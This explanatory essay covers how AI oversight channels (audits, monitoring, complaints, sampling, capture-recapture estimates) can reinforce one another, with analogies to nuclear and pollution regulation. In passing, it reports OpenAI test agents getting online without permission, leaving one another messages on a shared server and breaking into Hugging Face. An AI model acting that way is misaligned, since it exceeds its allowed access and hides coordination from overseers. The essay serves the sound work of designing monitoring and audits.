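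In August 2001 the commission had asked plants at risk to check their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted more time. The commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The commission's inspector general later found that the staff had agreed largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy. In 2006 the company that ran the plant for FirstEnergy accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the commission, and agreed to pay $28 million.

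Inspection did eventually find the cavity before the lining broke, because the check that the commission had demanded led to the repair that revealed it. Inspection would have found it years earlier if someone had insisted on seeing clean metal. The clogged filters also show that monitoring can produce evidence of a hidden flaw without anyone understanding what the evidence means, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026.

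AI inspectors can face similar obstacles if a company shows them only part of what they need. If Apollo found no problem under the limits it says OpenAI set, there may have been no problem, or the evidence may have been in records Apollo never saw.

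## Using the channels together

At Davis-Besse, the clogged filters gave staff a reason to look for corroding steel, but no rule required them to. If unexplained rust had automatically led to an inspection, someone might have found the cavity years earlier. AI companies and regulators can write similar rules, so that a finding from one channel prompts a check through another.

### How one channel sets off another

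Complaints and news reports can lead to an official inspection, as they did with the Teslas that braked for no reason. The complaints showed a pattern, and the records the regulator then demanded could help explain it.

Inspectors can tell monitoring staff what to look for. If an inspector learns that a company's agents are leaving one another messages on a shared server, as OpenAI's agents did, staff can search the logs of every other server for similar messages and set up an alert for new ones.

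A published audit gives journalists and insiders specific claims to check. If auditors report that a company monitors all its internal agents, an employee who knows of an unmonitored group can point out the error. For audits meant to provide the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for such employees and rewards for what they report. They also think auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

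These links work only if somebody has to respond. OpenAI's staff received an alert about the agents' messages on 27 June and let the test continue. A rule could have required people outside the testing team to examine the problem before the test continued. Such a rule needs a threshold, or reviewers will spend their time on false alarms. Vadlamani and colleagues propose continuously estimating how often a system breaks a stated limit, and a regulator could inspect whenever the estimate got too high. This method suits hiring software, where a selection ratio below 0.8 is a recognised warning sign. It is harder to apply to safety, which researchers have defined less precisely.

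### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check each part of a company as often as that part changes.

| What auditors check | How it changes | When they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security | Slowly | In a deep review once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | At particular moments | After each important event |
| The model's behaviour, its settings, how people use it | All the time | Continuously, with automated tools |

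Each finding would state its assumptions, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed in a way that affected the finding, some or all of the finding would no longer apply until auditors had checked it again.

Suppose auditors had confirmed in April 2026 that OpenAI's test agents could not reach the internet. That finding would have lapsed by 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, because agents had by then got online without permission. OpenAI would then have needed a new review, even if nobody understood what the agents were doing. But the auditors would have known about the internet access only if an automated check or the team that noticed it had alerted them.

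Companies with information security certificates already have to keep their safeguards working and correct weaknesses as conditions change. Brundage and colleagues expect this to be harder for AI, because developers update their systems more often and experts have not agreed on how large a change should require a new review. Auditors could never keep up if every small update cancelled a finding, but if only a new model did, a finding could stay in force after a dangerous change of settings.

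### How many audits are enough

Auditors cannot examine everything, so they take samples. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many samples auditors would need for a new kind of audit, which tests whether researchers understand the work they are responsible for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". People who don't understand a change are less likely to notice a fault in it.

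The auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it. They would then spend perhaps 90 minutes questioning the people responsible, at short enough notice that nobody could cram. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Between them, they would have to be able to explain every important part of the work, but not why the model behaves as it does. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had corrected the failure.

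Let f be the share of pieces of work that would fail. By the same reasoning as for test prompts, n random audits all miss the problem with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability d, the auditors need

n ≥ ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

The first three rows below come from Bodkin and colleagues, and the last two extend their calculation to rarer failures.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
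|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

For rare failures, a 99% chance takes about 4.6/f audits, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many.

These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only 60%, they would need 29 audits instead of 17 when a quarter of the work would fail. A smaller pool requires fewer audits. If a team had produced 100 pieces of work, five of which would fail, 59 audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 90 for a very large pool with the same failure rate.

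Seventeen audits can therefore reveal that understanding has broken down across a company, which is the main danger that concerns Bodkin and colleagues. But the audits have only a 1.7% chance of including a single dangerous change among 1,000. For rarer failures, Bodkin and colleagues recommend also looking for warning signs, such as code that no person seems to have reviewed. They would keep some audits random so that auditors could follow trends.

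### Random and targeted inspections

A trial in Gujarat tested what happens when a regulator adds random inspections to those it chooses itself. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied 960 industrial plants, including the factories in their earlier trial of pollution auditors. The state regulator made extra inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, each of these plants was guaranteed a visit early in the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

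The regulator inspected these plants more than twice as often as the others, but the plants complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong places, because inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on them than on the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator made its own choices, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year.

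In simulations based on the trial, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure depends on the researchers' model of how plants and officials behave, so it is weaker evidence than the trial's direct result. The researchers also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better measurements would have reduced pollution further.

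Regulators also have to act on what inspections find. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a plant that the regulator inspected in September 2008 but did not order to close until January 2009. The plant installed new equipment 16 days after the order. The regulator apparently found this inadequate and issued a second order in May, which it withdrew in June after the plant changed its production process. At plants without the extra inspections, officials decided to take no further action about 83% of the time. A company that expects no action has little reason to worry about another inspection.

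California's random workplace inspections reduced injuries, so random visits can work. The Gujarat trial suggests that a regulator does better by using the information it has, even if that information is poor. For AI, this information can come from complaints, incident reports and monitoring.

Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 internal AI systems have a serious flaw. Warning signs point to 100 systems, and 30 of those are flawed. If inspectors examine ten of the 100, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one flawed system. If they pick ten at random from all 1,000, the chance is about 40%. But the other 20 flawed systems show no warning signs, so inspectors who follow only those signs will never find them. It therefore makes sense to use most inspections to follow up warning signs and some to check systems at random, which also shows how many flawed systems the warning signs miss.

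### Estimating what nobody has found

When two channels search the same system, the overlap between their findings can suggest how many flaws both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, tag them and let them go, then check how many animals in a later catch have tags. If few do, the population is probably large.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. If one channel finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m are common to both, the estimated total is

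N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose auditors find 40 flaws, outsiders find 30, and 12 are common to both. The outsiders found 12 of the auditors' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all flaws, there are 100 in total. Together the two groups found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which would leave 42 undetected.

This estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12. A version of the formula adjusted for small numbers gives a total of about 97, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65 to 129. The number of unseen flaws could therefore be from about 7 to 71.

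The interval also assumes that a flaw the auditors find is no easier than others for outsiders to find. Suppose there are 200 flaws, 50 easy to spot and 150 hard. Auditors find 30 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, while outsiders find 20 easy and 10 hard. If their searches are otherwise independent, both will find about 12 of the same easy flaws and probably one or none of the same hard flaws. The formula then gives a total of 92 to 100, about half the true number. It would also miss any flaws that neither group could detect.

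The estimate can also be too high. Auditors who study a model's weights and journalists who interview its users may find few of the same flaws because they look in different places. Two reports of one flaw may describe it so differently that nobody matches them. If researchers recognised only 8 of the 12 shared flaws, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes the same problem in ecology, where errors in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" individuals that nobody catches again.

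Using one channel to trigger another also spoils the estimate. If outsiders sent all 30 of their findings to the auditors, who confirmed each one, the auditors' list would grow from 40 flaws to 58 and the overlap from 12 to 30. The formula would then give a total of 58, as if no flaws remained unseen. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with aviation accidents. Its researchers dropped a plan to compare their dataset with two global lists because the dataset already included both. Auditors can avoid this problem by recording how each finding began and counting only those that each channel made independently.

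### Software defects and missing records

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document or program. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that it tends to underestimate the remaining defects because software does not fully meet the method's assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. An estimate from two AI detection channels therefore deserves caution, though channels may differ more than inspectors do.

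Researchers can test the method by planting known defects. The Lean paper describes two experiments in which professionals inspected four documents, each containing 15 to 29 known defects. Auditing games with several planted flaws could test the method for AI in the same way.

The method has been tried on AI agents' logs. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions. In the main test, Theodoro shut down the log-forwarding programs for 15 to 45 seconds, and on average about 7% of the agents' actions then left no record. Theodoro compared two logs with the final state of the data the agents had worked on, while a separate ledger kept the true count.

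With all three sources, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two logs, which had lost entries in the same outage, it contained the true number in 10 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons, and counting these as failures would lower the success rate with all three sources from 97% to about 90%. The results come from one test setup, but they show how much the method can improve by adding a source that fails for different reasons. A company's monitoring and its reports to regulators may depend on the same logs, while users' complaints do not.

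The method can also fail without any visible sign. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but was barely wider than before.

There seems to be no published estimate of this kind for AI incidents. The obvious lists to compare are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. But matching them would be difficult, because the two define incidents differently and some stories in the OECD's list combine several events.

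Both lists also depend on the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that people collect the AI Incident Database's cases from news and other media, and OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes software that draws on international news outlets. An incident that no journalist covers is likely to be missing from both. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. An estimate of unseen incidents based on the lists' overlap would therefore probably be too low. Comparing news reports with confidential reports to regulators would be more useful, if regulators allowed it.

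Even an accurate total would count a trivial flaw and a catastrophic one equally. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) instead examines how likely a user is to encounter an undiscovered defect. Dividing the number of problems reported exactly once by the total number of reports gives a simple estimate of something similar. If 20 problems appear only once among 500 reports, the chance that the next report describes a new problem is about 4%. But repairing the software can change that chance, because removing one defect may let users reach others that it had blocked.
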